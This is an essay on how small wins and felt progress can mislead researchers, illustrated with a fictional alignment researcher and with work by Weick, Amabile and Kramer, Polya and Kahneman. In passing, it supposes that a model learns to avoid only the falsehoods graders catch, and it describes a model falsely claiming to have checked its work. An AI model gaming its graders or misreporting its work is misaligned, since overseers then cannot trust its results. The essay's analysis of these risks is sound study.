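# Small wins and the feeling of progress as a misleading signal in research

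## Small wins, the feeling of progress and the problem a researcher means to solve

People who work on hard problems rarely know how far they are from a solution. They judge their progress by smaller results, such as a lemma that holds up or an experiment that works, and each one makes them feel closer. The organisational theorist Karl Weick called concrete, finished results of moderate importance *small wins*, and Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer later found that progress in meaningful work is the event people most associate with a good working day. This feeling is useful because it keeps people working.

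The feeling of progress can also mislead researchers. A researcher may set out to solve one problem, make no headway, and turn to an easier one close by. Successes then come steadily and feel like progress. They are progress on the easier problem, but they may not bring the original one any closer to being solved. This worry comes up often in research on aligning very capable AI systems, so the example below comes from that field.

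### What alignment is, and where the feedback runs out

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want them to do. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) starts from the minimal conception that a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, and traces many disagreements among researchers to the question of what exactly they are trying to align. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that "what people want" is also ambiguous, since an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and that nobody can observe intentions directly.

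Much alignment work gets ordinary feedback. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a doctor can mark the answer wrong, and the developers can retrain the model and check it again. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this feedback makes it fairly easy to oversee systems less capable than people. He expects the process to fail once a system is smarter than its overseers, because they may be unable to follow what it does and its faults may be too subtle for them to catch. They would then have "no way of obtaining ground truth", meaning no reliably correct answers to check the system against.

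*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where anyone competent can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Mathematical proof is crisp, so people could still verify the proofs of a model that surpassed every living mathematician. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a large body of experiments implies about a model's safety. A reviewer can approve a bad answer to such a question and never learn of the mistake.

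Most sciences correct errors of judgement after they surface in use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe way to do this, because nobody can responsibly put a very capable system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberately built-in faults.

Good stand-ins are hard to find. In a 2024 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explained that measuring progress in oversight requires tasks that come from the real world, that people cannot judge unaided, and that still have a known answer. Real tasks that difficult rarely have known answers. An Anthropic paper, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), proposed a partial solution, which is to choose tasks that human specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists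 and current AI systems cannot, so that the specialists can supply the answers. Researchers have since made some progress with oversight methods in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### One researcher's year

Suppose a researcher wants to know that a highly capable model will act as intended when nobody can check its work. That is her *target problem*, the problem she set out to solve. Because she wants to know this, the problem would remain unsolved if the model happened to behave well in unchecked work but no one had grounds to rely on it.

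She can't run that experiment, but she can take a test set of 1,000 questions whose answers people can grade and try to lower the rate of bad answers. This is her *neighbouring problem*, an easier problem close to the target and the one she works on. The choice is sensible because both problems involve the same kind of model and the same training methods, and few people would trust a model when no one is checking its answers if it gives bad ones when someone is.

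In January her graders mark 180 of the 1,000 answers as bad. (The figures are invented.) She reads all 180 and notices that in many of them the model accepts a false premise in the question, so she writes training examples in which it corrects the premise. By April the count is 110. Over the summer she works on another fault, that the model often claims to have checked things it hasn't, and removes most of it by changing how training rewards answers. In August the count is 50. She writes a paper, a conference accepts it, and another group gets the same result on a different model. By December the count is 20. As a check, colleagues who haven't seen her training data write 1,000 new questions, and the graders mark 23 of the answers as bad. Her manager is delighted. The company uses the method in its product, and customers get fewer bad answers.

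Her *felt progress*, meaning a person's sincere sense of getting closer to a goal whether or not they are, is based on real successes. The graders were competent, and the fresh questions show that she had done more than fit the model to one test. Published work can be similar. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes work on ten alignment failures, measures the results with public benchmarks and automated audits, and cautions that these are only proxies for misalignment in deployment.

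Now suppose a friend asks in December how the work on trustworthy AI is going. "Very well" is the natural reply. It takes for granted a further statement that people seldom spell out: that success on the neighbouring problem brings the target problem closer to solution. This is the *bridging claim*, and a little arithmetic shows how much rests on it. Let *g* be the share of the model's work that people can grade, *e*₁ the rate of bad results in that share, and *e*₂ the rate in all the rest. The overall rate is then

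*g* · *e*₁ + (1 − *g*) · *e*₂.

If the test set is a fair sample of the gradable work, her year of work lowered *e*₁ from 18% to 2%. Where people can grade nine-tenths of what the model does, that alone lowers the overall rate by 14.4 percentage points. Where they can grade only a tenth, it lowers the rate by 1.6 points, and the overall rate depends almost entirely on *e*₂, which nobody has measured. Her bridging claim is that whatever lowered *e*₁ also lowered *e*₂, or at least put people in a better position to find out.

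The claim may well be true. The model may have learned to avoid falsehoods in general, in which case *e*₂ has fallen too. But it may have learned to avoid only the falsehoods that graders catch, in which case *e*₂ is unchanged or worse. The December count could be 20 either way. The researcher's test set also consists of questions, while her target concerns a model at work, and how a model answers can differ from how it acts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises drawing conclusions about what deployed AI agents do from a common kind of test, in which a model responds to a written description of a situation.

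People can state a bridging claim and argue over it. For example, in the discussion under Hubinger's essay, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso claims that an aligned model can help oversee a successor that is only slightly more capable, and that successor can help with the next, so success with today's models carries forward a step at a time. Hubinger replies that this is the main hope, and his too, but that he expects the gap between successive models to keep growing. Their disagreement is about AI systems and doesn't depend on how either of them feels about the past year's results.

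### Motivation, the neighbouring problem and the target problem

Three questions about felt progress are easy to confuse: whether it motivates people, whether it tracks success on the neighbouring problem, and whether it tracks success on the target problem. Answering yes to one does not settle the other two.

In *How to solve it*, a guide to mathematical problem solving first published in 1945, George Polya observes that people feel the pace of their progress keenly, with elation when it is fast and depression when it is slow. The elation may keep them working, but any such effect comes from believing that they are making progress, and would be the same if the test set were worthless.

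The researcher's feeling of progress mostly tracks success on the neighbouring problem, because graders check the results. When she senses that a change to the training has worked, she gets their count a few days later and finds out if she was wrong. Polya gives a general reason for trusting such feelings. A hunter misreads the traces of his game now and then, but he must be right on average, or he could not make a living. Experts likewise learn from experience how things look and feel when a solution is near.

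Even a researcher who measures progress on the problem she means to solve can feel closer to solving it than she is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked people to assess an AI system's answers and found that participants grew more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were incorrect. Graders with that tendency would pass some bad answers as good, so the researcher would overestimate her progress.

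A hunter can trust his sense of getting close because he finds out whether he has caught anything. The researcher cannot trust hers in the same way on the target problem. She has never seen a highly capable model succeed or fail at work that nobody could check, so she has had no chance to learn what being close to a solution feels like. She learned her sense of progress from the graders. Somebody still has to judge how far a result on a stand-in applies to the real system, and Bowkis and colleagues count that judgement among the fuzzy tasks that people do badly and cannot easily check.

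A researcher can be pleased with measured progress on one problem without mistaking it for progress on a harder one. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) reports that by Anthropic's best available measure, its models became much better aligned over six months of 2025. He still describes the work as "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. He is optimistic about the harder problem too, but he argues for that separately. He says people need only build an AI researcher that is about as good as themselves and trustworthy enough to take on the harder problem. Whether that bridging claim is true doesn't depend on how well the past year's work went.

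Researchers can also feel that they are making no progress when they are. Polya admits that he once gave up a line of work because he saw no signs of progress, and that someone who followed it a little further made an important discovery. A researcher who works directly on the target problem and feels stuck for a year may be similarly close to a discovery, or she may really be stuck.

### Starting with an easier problem

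None of this counts against working on an easier problem first, which is normal in science and often the best thing to do. Polya calls such a problem an auxiliary problem, one that people take up in the hope that it will help with another, and he regards inventing good ones as a mark of intelligence. Take the equation

*x*⁴ − 13*x*² + 36 = 0.

Writing *y* for *x*² turns *x*⁴ − 13*x*² + 36 = 0 into *y*² − 13*y* + 36 = 0, which is a school exercise. Its solutions are *y* = 4 and *y* = 9, so *x* is 2, −2, 3 or −3. Solving either equation solves the other, and anyone can check this bridging claim with algebra, so a person who feels progress on the easy equation is justified in feeling it about the hard one.

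Another of Polya's examples is closer to the researcher's situation. Someone wants the diagonal of a box with edges *a*, *b* and *c*, and begins with the diagonal *d* of a flat rectangle with sides *a* and *b*. Pythagoras's theorem gives *d*² = *a*² + *b*², which is correct but isn't the answer. To get from the rectangle to the box, the solver has to notice that *d* meets the third edge at a right angle. The theorem then applies again, and the square of the box's diagonal is *d*² + *c*², or *a*² + *b*² + *c*². Polya describes the easier problem in such cases as a stepping stone, useful once the solver has found a suitable remark to add to it. In her year, the researcher has solved the easier problem, with answers people can grade, but she does not yet have the remark that would take her from there to work they can't grade.

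An easier problem can also help before anyone has found the connecting step. A reader commenting on *Solve a simpler version of the problem* (2025), a statistics blog post, notes that complex problems often have hidden assumptions, and that simplifying the problems forces people to make some of those assumptions explicit. For instance, to write a grading guide, the researcher had to decide what "as intended" means in a thousand particular cases. Those decisions may help more with the target problem than the falling count does.

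Polya warns that time spent on the auxiliary problem is taken from the original one, and some alignment researchers accuse their field of *streetlighting*, which means working where results are easy to get rather than where the answer is likely to be. Whether the auxiliary problem was worth the time depends on the bridging claim, and the researcher may have excellent reasons for believing hers. She goes wrong only if she counts the feeling of having had a good year among those reasons, and concludes from it that a highly capable model is now closer to being safe to leave unchecked.

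## Why small wins keep people working

Each fall in the alignment researcher's count of bad answers gave her a reason to carry on with slow, repetitive work. In *Small Wins* (1984), Karl Weick proposed a theory of why results like these keep people going, although he was writing about social reformers. He argued that social science had done so little to solve social problems because people often describe the problems in a way that leaves them unable to act.

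### How a large problem stops people

Weick's examples are circular problems, in which the attempted solution brings the problem back. A city builds a multilane highway to ease congestion, but the new road draws people away from public transport and soon becomes as crowded as the old one. Another city hires more police, pays for them by cutting schools and job training, and ends up with more poverty and more crime. People describe problems this way to convey how serious they are, but this leaves their listeners with no obvious place to start.

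Weick thinks this does harm in two ways. It exceeds people's *bounded rationality*, the limited amount that anyone can take in and work out, so they fall back on mental shortcuts. It also raises their *arousal*, or how keyed up they are. Here he relies on the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old generalisation in psychology that performance first improves and then gets worse as arousal rises, with the decline starting sooner on harder tasks. People past the peak revert to whatever they learned first, lose their newest skills, and treat new situations as more familiar than they are. Hearing that a problem is urgent may still help someone who already knows what to do, but it hurts people who have yet to work that out.

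Weick admits the law is coarse and reports mixed support for one finding he uses, that arousal makes attention more selective. He also assumes, without evidence, that most people who care about social problems feel intensely about them most of the time.

Encouragement can increase stress instead of helping. Weick borrows from the psychologist J. E. McGrath the idea that stress grows with the importance of a task and with uncertainty about the outcome, which is greatest when the task is about as hard as people can manage. A hopeless problem therefore causes little stress, because people take failure for granted. If someone persuades them that they can make a difference, the outcome becomes uncertain, their stress rises, and they "become disabled by their own optimism," as Weick writes.

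His solution is the small win, a task that people can clearly do and that counts only once it is complete and implemented. When people break a large problem into small wins, failing at any one of them does little harm. Each task also demands less, such as getting one city to discipline its polluters instead of cleaning up pollution everywhere, so people think they can do at least that much. This lowers their stress, which lets them use the skills that complex work needs. They also find out quickly whether their work succeeded, because cause and effect are more closely linked in a small project.

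Small wins can rouse people as well as calm them. The community organiser Saul Alinsky once persuaded a demoralised neighbourhood group to picket for the return of an infant medical service, knowing they would have got it just by asking. They won, and people who had more or less given up found new energy, even though they had overcome no real obstacle.

Finished pieces also survive interruptions. Weick repeats a fable about someone who has to count a thousand sheets of paper and loses count whenever she is interrupted. If she counts them straight through, an interruption can make her recount as many as 999 sheets. If she puts them in stacks of 100, she has to recount at most nine stacks and 99 loose sheets, or 108 items. If she also makes stacks of ten, she has to recount at most 27 items.

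### Five lawsuits and a pound of rayon

When William Ruckelshaus became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s, he had a mandate to clean up every part of the environment. He put most of that work aside and, on the day the agency opened, announced lawsuits against five cities for water pollution under an obscure 80-year-old law. Weick takes the story from an unpublished manuscript by Tom Peters, whose doctoral thesis first described small wins. Peters credits the lawsuits with starting a long series of successes.

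The lawsuits fit Weick's definition a little awkwardly. On the first day, Ruckelshaus had completed only an announcement, which had not made any river cleaner. Air pollution was also a more visible problem than water pollution. Weick calls such first steps "only modestly related to a final outcome" and values them because people could build on them and because they signalled that the agency was serious and competent.

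Weick draws on a 1965 study by S. Hollander, who traced the falling cost of making rayon yarn at five DuPont plants between 1929 and 1960. At the Old Hickory plant, the cost fell from 53.51 cents a pound in 1929 to 17.55 cents in 1951. Technical changes accounted for about three-quarters of the savings, and the rest came from things like better raw material and management. Most of the technical changes were minor, like introducing forklift trucks, and they came from people who knew the process because they worked with it. Hollander credited minor changes with 79% or more of the reduction at four of the plants, and with 46% at the fifth, a new plant making a new product.

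The bridging claim in the rayon plants was trivial. DuPont wanted cheap rayon, so a change that took a tenth of a cent off the cost of a pound of yarn directly served that goal. Alcoholics Anonymous, another of Weick's examples, is similar, because a lifetime of sobriety is made up of sober days. Ruckelshaus, on the other hand, had to bet that suing five cities over water would put the agency in a stronger position for everything else, and by Peters's account it did.

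Even at DuPont, the number of minor improvements fell close to zero ten to fifteen years after a major change. Weick suggests that the minor changes may have depended on the major ones before them. A manager who projected the savings forward in the eighth year could have been badly wrong.

Weick chose his cases to illustrate an argument, and nearly all of them are successes. He does not report how many small wins led to nothing further. The article makes a good case that small wins can work this way, but it does not show how often they do.

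### The next solvable problem

Weick says that small wins are usually scattered rather than successive steps toward a goal. After a win, people can see the next solvable problem, but it seldom matches what an outsider would judge to be the next logical step. At most, the wins all go in the same general direction, or all lead away from some bad state of affairs. Somebody later summarizes them as a consistent line of development, and Weick warns readers not to mistake that summary for the way things happened. He thinks that nobody can plot a series of wins carefully in advance, because conditions change and each win alters them further.

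Over the year, the alignment researcher took up each fault because it was the next one she could see how to fix. That is a sensible way to work, but it isn't a planned route to the target problem, though it would look like one in a conference talk.

Near the end of the article, Weick asks whether his theory needs arousal at all. People may simply judge what is possible, and he imagines someone who can't cure cancer and so works to make dying patients more comfortable. He prefers his own explanation of this behaviour to the rival one. He doesn't object to the switch, and has no reason to, since comfort matters a great deal to the patients. The carer also wouldn't mistake ten years of success at relieving pain for progress towards a cure. That mistake is more likely when the neighbouring problem looks so much like the target problem that a person can lose track of which one she is solving.

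### From social reform to research

Weick's account of stress probably applies to research too. A mathematician facing a famous conjecture can freeze as easily as a city official facing crime, and a lemma gives her something she can finish. She also won't have to prove it again if her grant runs out and she comes back to the problem three years later.

Weick also compares small wins to miniature experiments in which people discover where the resistance is. Campaigners against sexist language found that their opponents were more dispersed and less formidable than they expected. Researchers learn from small results in a similar way. They may discover that a method fails for an unexpected reason, and that reason may matter for the target problem even if the result does not.

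Other parts of the argument depend on the problem being social. When reformers win, allies join them, opponents change their habits and money arrives, so the next attempt happens under different conditions. Weick even thinks that people's confidence can bring about the success they expect, because most social situations are so loosely organised that firm action gives them some order. But researchers' confidence doesn't make a conjecture more likely to be true. The researcher's December paper may well bring her a bigger budget and two new colleagues, which could help with the target problem. But funders who have watched a test-set score improve may prefer to pay for another test set.

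One of Weick's own examples, from American football, can also be used to argue against treating small wins as evidence. By February 1980 the Pittsburgh Steelers had won 88 games and lost 27 under their coach, Chuck Noll. They had won 59 and lost one against teams that lost more than half their games, and won 29 and lost 26 against teams that won more than half. Weick concludes that the Steelers became great by consistently winning the easy games. That is reasonable for a football team, because an easy win counts as much in the standings as a hard one. But someone who used only the 59 easy wins to predict how the Steelers would do against a strong opponent would expect a near-certain victory, when they actually won 53% of those games.

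Weick also wants people to be optimistic, and suggests that psychologists may have a duty to be. He writes approvingly that "wins encourage us to put the most favorable construction on actions and events". That may be good advice for a campaigner, whose optimism can help bring about what she hopes for, but a researcher who reads her own results that way will overrate them.

Policy researchers who have taken up Weick's idea don't assume that small wins add up. Termeer and Dewulf (2018), in *A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox*, propose that evaluators first identify and value small wins, then separately analyse whether the mechanisms needed for them to accumulate into transformative change are active. Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken, in *Small wins for grand challenges*, conclude that bottom-up mechanisms of this kind reinforce each other but, with limited policy support,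 are generally too weak to transform existing practice.

Termeer still argues for small wins over master plans and moonshots, in a book she discussed with the magazine Resource (2026) in January 2026. The magazine gives the example of a poultry farmer who decided to keep his laying hens more humanely and feed them only leftovers from other production. Farmers abroad have since adopted his approach.

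### What people wrote in their diaries

Weick reasoned about how small wins should affect people. Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer later had evidence from ordinary working days, collected in a study that Amabile led around the turn of the century. The study covered 238 people in 26 project teams at seven companies that made high-tech goods, chemicals or consumer products. Every project required new ideas (one was to develop an ultra-strong fibre), so these people were closer to researchers than most office workers are.

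Each working day, throughout a project or one phase of it, the participants received a form by email. They rated their mood, motivation and working environment, mostly on seven-point scales. Then they described one event from the day that stood out and was relevant to the project. The question did not mention progress. Participants returned about three-quarters of the forms, nearly 12,000 in all. Coders who did not know the participants split the descriptions into separate events, about 65,000 according to a Faith & Leadership interview with Amabile. For each event, they recorded its type and how the writer seemed to feel about it.

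The researchers then picked out people's best and worst days and compared what had happened on them. In *The Worth of Small Wins*, Amabile and Kramer (2019) report that progress occurred on 76% of the best days, far more often than any other kind of event. Setbacks were the most prominent event on the worst days. Amabile and Kramer called the link between progress and good days the progress principle.

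Most of this progress was minor. A software engineer wrote, "I smashed that bug that's been frustrating me for almost a calendar week." He was delighted, even though the three teammates who would have been involved were out that day and nobody was there to congratulate him. Amabile and Kramer found that nearly 28% of small events had a big effect on how people felt, but most did not.

Amabile told the journalist Mark Espiner (2026), in *Teresa Amabile on the science of motivation*, that she had expected recognition and praise to rank first. When progress came first by a wide margin, she thought it must be a mistake and insisted on rerunning the analysis. Business audiences told her the finding was obvious, so she and Kramer asked 669 managers to rank five things that motivate employees. The list included recognition and incentives, according to their website, The Progress Principle. Support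 for progress came last, and only 5% of the managers put it first, compared with the 20% expected if they had answered at random.

Amabile calls the survey "very small", and it is weaker evidence than the diaries. It does suggest that the finding is less obvious than her audiences claimed, but it doesn't show that the managers were wrong, because they were answering a different question. How often an event appears on good days depends on how common it is as well as how much it lifts people. Praise might do more for a person than progress does and still appear on few of her best days because she seldom gets any.

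### Setbacks and meaning

Setbacks affected people more than progress did. *Beware of the power of negative events at work*, an excerpt from Amabile and Kramer's 2011 book, reports that setbacks reduced happiness more than twice as strongly as progress raised it, and increased frustration more than three times as strongly as progress reduced it. The same seemed true of minor events, and people wrote longer entries about bad events than about good or neutral ones.

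A rough calculation shows what this could mean for the choice of a problem. Suppose that a success adds one unit of happiness, that a setback takes away two, and that the effects simply add up. If *p* is the share of events that are successes, a person breaks even when

*p* = 2(1 − *p*), so *p* = 2/3.

If a setback raises a researcher's frustration three times as much as a success lowers it, she needs to succeed three-quarters of the time to keep her frustration from growing. Hard problems rarely go that well, but an easier neighbouring problem might, so a researcher who followed her mood would tend to drift towards it without deciding to. This is a conjecture, because Amabile and Kramer studied the diaries of people working on projects their companies had set, and did not look at whether anyone drifted.

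The progress also had to be in work that people found meaningful. Amabile told Faith & Leadership that some of the diarists got a great deal done on work they didn't care about, and that this didn't necessarily lift their spirits. The work need not be grand; Amabile and Kramer say people only need to feel they are contributing to something worthwhile.

For someone working on a neighbouring problem, that feeling may come from the bridging claim. A lower count on a test set is fairly dull in itself, but it is exciting to someone who believes it makes powerful AI systems more trustworthy. Each success is more satisfying if she accepts the claim, so she has a motive to accept it that doesn't depend on whether it is true.

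Amabile advises leaders to help people connect tedious daily tasks with a higher purpose. She cites research by Adam Grant at a university's fundraising call centre, where staff made more calls and raised more money after a short visit from a student who had benefited from the fundraising. The callers learned something true about where the money went, but a manager might get much the same effect, at least for a while, from a connection that turned out to be false.

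### What the diaries leave open

The 76% is the share of best days that had progress, and people can easily mistake it for the share of progress days that were among the best. An example shows the difference, though only the 76% in it comes from the study. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 diary days were the best, so 76 of those had progress, and that half of the other 900 days had progress too. Then 76 of the 526 days with progress were among the best, or about 14%, compared with 24 of the 474 days without it, or about 5%. Days with progress would be nearly three times as likely to be among the best, but about six in seven of them still would not be.

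Each diarist also rated the day and described it in one sitting. Someone who had been cheerful since the morning might look back for an event that stood out and choose one that went well. The good mood would then partly explain the report of progress, whereas Amabile and Kramer argue that progress improves mood.

Mood may also help people make progress. Amabile and Kramer found that people were more creative on days when they felt happier, and also on the following day, even after controlling for their mood on that second day. Amabile describes a feedback loop in which people who feel better perform better and then feel better still. That is plausible, but with cause running in both directions, the 76% figure doesn't show how large either effect is. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving only some people a sense of progress, as they do in studies of artificial progress.

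The main gap in this evidence about misleading progress is that the diary writers judged for themselves what counted as progress. The software engineer could run his program and see that the bug was gone, but other entries must have described things that nobody could check so quickly, such as a promising design or a productive meeting. Colleagues and managers did rate people and projects every month. But the 76% comes from comparing people's descriptions of events with their own accounts of how they felt, so it would have been the same if all 26 projects had later failed.

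In Amabile and Kramer's study, the company whose leaders most consistently supported progress was also the most successful and was still thriving years later. The company that put the most obstacles in people's way was sold to a smaller rival, which closed the acquired offices and factories within two years of the study. Amabile and Kramer caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few companies. A failing company also gives its staff plenty of setbacks, so the decline may have caused their misery.

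### Later evidence

Nobody is likely to repeat the diary study at full scale. Amabile told Espiner that people in business are now too busy to fill in such diary forms, and that a researcher today would not get three-quarters of them back. Other researchers have tested parts of the finding with smaller or simpler studies.

In *Recognizing Developers' Emotions while Programming* (2020), Girardi, Fucci and colleagues gave 23 computer science students half an hour to write a program and interrupted them every five minutes to ask how they felt and how well they were getting on. The students who felt better also reported more progress, as two earlier studies, of eight and 17 programmers, had found. In interviews afterwards, the students most often attributed their good feelings to being able to build the solution piece by piece. Their sense of progress was also roughly right, since they reported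 being stuck 63% of the time and only four of them finished.

That result gives some reason to trust felt progress, but the conditions were favourable. The students worked directly on an assigned problem for only half an hour and could run their code to see whether it worked. The study also doesn't show whether mood affects perceived progress or the reverse. Girardi and colleagues used mood to predict perceived progress in their statistical model, whereas Amabile and Kramer treat progress as the cause of mood, and the correlation is consistent with both.

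*Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being*, a meta-analysis of 108 independent samples covering many kinds of goals, found a correlation of .43 between success in pursuing goals and well-being, so either one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. The link was stronger when studies measured progress towards a goal than when they measured reaching it, as one would expect if mood tracks how fast people approach their goals. This also means that people can get much of the benefit without ever reaching their goals.

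At work the link may be less dependable. Pomaki, Karoly and Maes, in *Linking Goal Progress to Subjective Well-Being at Work*, describe earlier findings as inconsistent. Their own study of 172 nurses found no direct association between progress on work goals and well-being, measured as job satisfaction and emotional exhaustion. The diary results may differ because Amabile and Kramer compared single days, and progress can improve someone's mood that day without making them more satisfied with their job.

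All of these studies relied largely on people's own reports of their progress. In *What Constitutes Successful Goal Pursuit*, Smyth, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2023) compared such reports with objective measures. In one dataset, university students set a target for their semester grades and rated their progress about a month later. The ratings explained only 12% of the variation in how close the students' final grades, obtained from the registrar, came to their targets. Across four datasets, covering 351 people with academic or weight-loss goals, self-reports explained between 5% and 39% of the variation in the objective measures.

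Some of the students' error is excusable because they gave their ratings about five weeks before the end of the semester, on average, and much could still change. But the number they were trying to judge was the goal itself, whereas the alignment researcher's count is only a stand-in for the goal.

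## How success on one problem comes to feel like progress on another

Progress on a stand-in can feel just like progress towards the goal, partly because of what produces the feeling in the first place.

### A feeling that depends on speed

In *Control Processes and Affect*, the psychologists Carver and Scheier (1998) think that good feelings come from how fast people are approaching what they want, rather than from getting it. In their theory, people pursue a goal much as a thermostat controls a room, by comparing where they are with where they want to be and acting to close the gap. A second process compares how fast the gap is closing with an expected rate. People feel good when the gap closes faster than they expect and bad when it closes more slowly.

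A simple way to write this is

feeling = *k*(*v* − *v*∗),

where *v* is the rate at which a person sees the gap closing, *v*∗ is the rate she expects, and *k* is a positive number for how strongly she reacts to the difference. The straight line is a simplification, but it shows what the feeling depends on. The size of the remaining gap is not in the formula, so someone far from her goal and moving fast feels better than someone who has nearly arrived but has slowed down.

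The alignment researcher's count of bad answers fell from 180 in January to 110 in April, 50 in August and 20 in December. That is about 23 fewer a month at first, then 15, then 7.5. If she expected a drop of 10 a month, she would have been happiest in the spring and disappointed in December, when she had her best score. But she may think in proportions instead, and by that measure her progress kept getting faster, because she removed about 15% of the remaining bad answers each month in the spring, 18% in the summer and 20% in the autumn.

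Either way, *v* comes from the graders' count. If *v*ₙ is the rate at which the gap closes on the neighbouring problem and *v*ₜ is the rate on the target problem, her feeling is *k*(*v*ₙ − *v*∗). If the graders are competent, this feeling accurately reflects how the neighbouring problem is going relative to her expectations. But it doesn't depend on *v*ₜ, so she would feel the same whether the gap on the target problem were closing, staying the same or widening.

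The bridging claim can go into the same notation as

*v*ₜ = *b* · *v*ₙ,

where *b* is the share of her progress that carries over. In DuPont's rayon plants *b* was 1. If her model has only learned to avoid the falsehoods that graders catch, *b* is zero or even negative. She can feel *v*ₙ, but she has to find out *b* in some other way.

Her expectations can make things worse. Suppose she spent the previous year on the target problem, got nowhere, and came to expect very little. If she brings that low *v*∗ to the neighbouring problem, ordinary progress will feel wonderful. The effect should fade as she gets used to the new pace, but by then she may have committed to spending years on the new problem.

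The evidence linking mood to the speed of progress is reasonably good. *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2017) describes two studies in which people reported on their experiences over two weeks, and their mood was correlated with the rate of progress they perceived. Phan and Beck, in *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect While Pursuing Multiple Sequential Goals*, similarly summarise earlier studies as showing that fast progress is pleasant and slow progress unpleasant. They point out that those earlier studies mostly covered situations in which people were unsure whether they would reach their goals. That limits the findings as a general theory of mood, but makes them relevant to research, where people are nearly always unsure.

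*Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* predicts that positive feelings lead to *coasting*, meaning that people ease off on the goal they feel good about. This is in tension with the progress principle, though the two may be compatible, since a win could stop someone from giving up and also let her relax a little. If the researcher takes her good feeling to mean that she is ahead on trustworthy AI, she might ease off on the parts of the target problem that she hasn't started, such as checking the bridging claim. This is only a guess, since nobody seems to have tested it on researchers.

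### Answering an easier question

Carver and Scheier's theory explains why the researcher feels good, but not why she would treat the feeling as evidence about a different problem. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick describe a process that might explain this, which they call *attribute substitution*. They argue that people who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier one instead, without noticing. A person means to assess one thing, the target attribute, but assesses a related thing that comes to mind more readily.

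In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gives the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. She may answer as if asked whether she can easily think of some that broke up quickly. She understands the original question, and could explain the difference between the two if anyone pointed it out.

The clearest evidence in the lecture concerns Tom W., a fictional graduate student. A short sketch describes him as intelligent, orderly, rather dull and fond of corny puns. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The experimenters had written the sketch so that Tom resembled students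 in the smaller fields. They had also told the third group that the sketch dated from his time in high school and was based on tests of dubious validity.

Anyone who took that warning seriously should have relied mostly on the sizes of the fields, but the ranking by probability was almost identical to the ranking by resemblance, with a correlation of .97. These participants used the sketch even though they knew some statistics and had been told why it was poor evidence.

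Another of Kahneman's examples is closer to the researcher's situation. In one survey, college students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was .66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman's explanation is that thinking about their dates put the students in a good or bad mood about that part of life, and they used this feeling to answer the broader question. The graders' reports are like the dating question, and the researcher gets them all year. When a friend asks in December how the work on trustworthy AI is going, she already has a feeling from those reports that she can answer with.

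People are especially likely to substitute their feelings for a harder judgment. Kahneman argues that people quickly and automatically like or dislike almost everything to some degree, and that they use this reaction to judge matters as different as the safety of chemicals and the prospects of an industry. Researchers trying to judge how much closer they are to a solution may instead answer the much easier question of how good the year has felt.

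Kahneman accepts, though, that people sometimes give the "wrong" answer because they have understood the question differently. The friend may only want to know whether the researcher is enjoying her job. "Very well" is then a good reply, and she makes a mistake only if she later relies on it to decide what to work on next.

Findings from surveys and fictional students also may not apply to a scientist who has thought about her field for ten years. Expertise may help, but it doesn't seem to protect completely. When Kahneman and Amos Tversky first worked together, they studied researchers with statistical training and found that the researchers' intuitions about evidence took too little account of sample size. They saw the same fault in themselves and their colleagues, and it affected real decisions about how large to make experiments.

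A cue can be useful even if it misleads in some conditions. People judge how far away a mountain is partly by how blurred it looks. This usually works, but on hazy days it makes mountains seem farther away than they are. Kahneman observes that people know when it is hazy and could allow for it, but mostly don't. The feeling of progress may work the same way. The alignment researcher knows that nobody has graded the work she ultimately cares about, but she has to remember to allow for that, because the feeling gives no sign of it.

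Reminders can help, as in experiments Kahneman cites where people used statistical information more after being told to think like statisticians. He also says that people who notice a substitution change or abandon their answer.

### What five wins are worth

The people who judged Tom W. gave poor evidence far too much weight. How much weight a win on the neighbouring problem deserves depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the win is if the approach is relevant to the target problem than if it isn't.

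Suppose, purely for illustration, that the researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that her approach bears on the target problem, and that she treats her wins as independent. Each attempt at the neighbouring problem succeeds with probability 0.9 if the approach does bear on the target, and still with probability 0.8 if it doesn't, because she chose the neighbouring problem for being tractable.

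Each win multiplies the odds in favour of her approach by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The odds start at 0.3/0.7, which is about 0.43. After five wins they are

0.43 × 1.125⁵ ≈ 0.77,

which is a probability of about 0.44. She should be somewhat more hopeful than before, but the approach is still more likely than not to be irrelevant to the target.

Now suppose that she wrongly puts the second figure at 0.3, because she assumes that an irrelevant approach would usually fail. Each win then triples the odds, and after five wins they are

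0.43 × 3⁵ ≈ 104,

or a probability of about 0.99.

| Wins so far | Probability if an irrelevant approach wins 80% of the time | Probability if she thinks it wins 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
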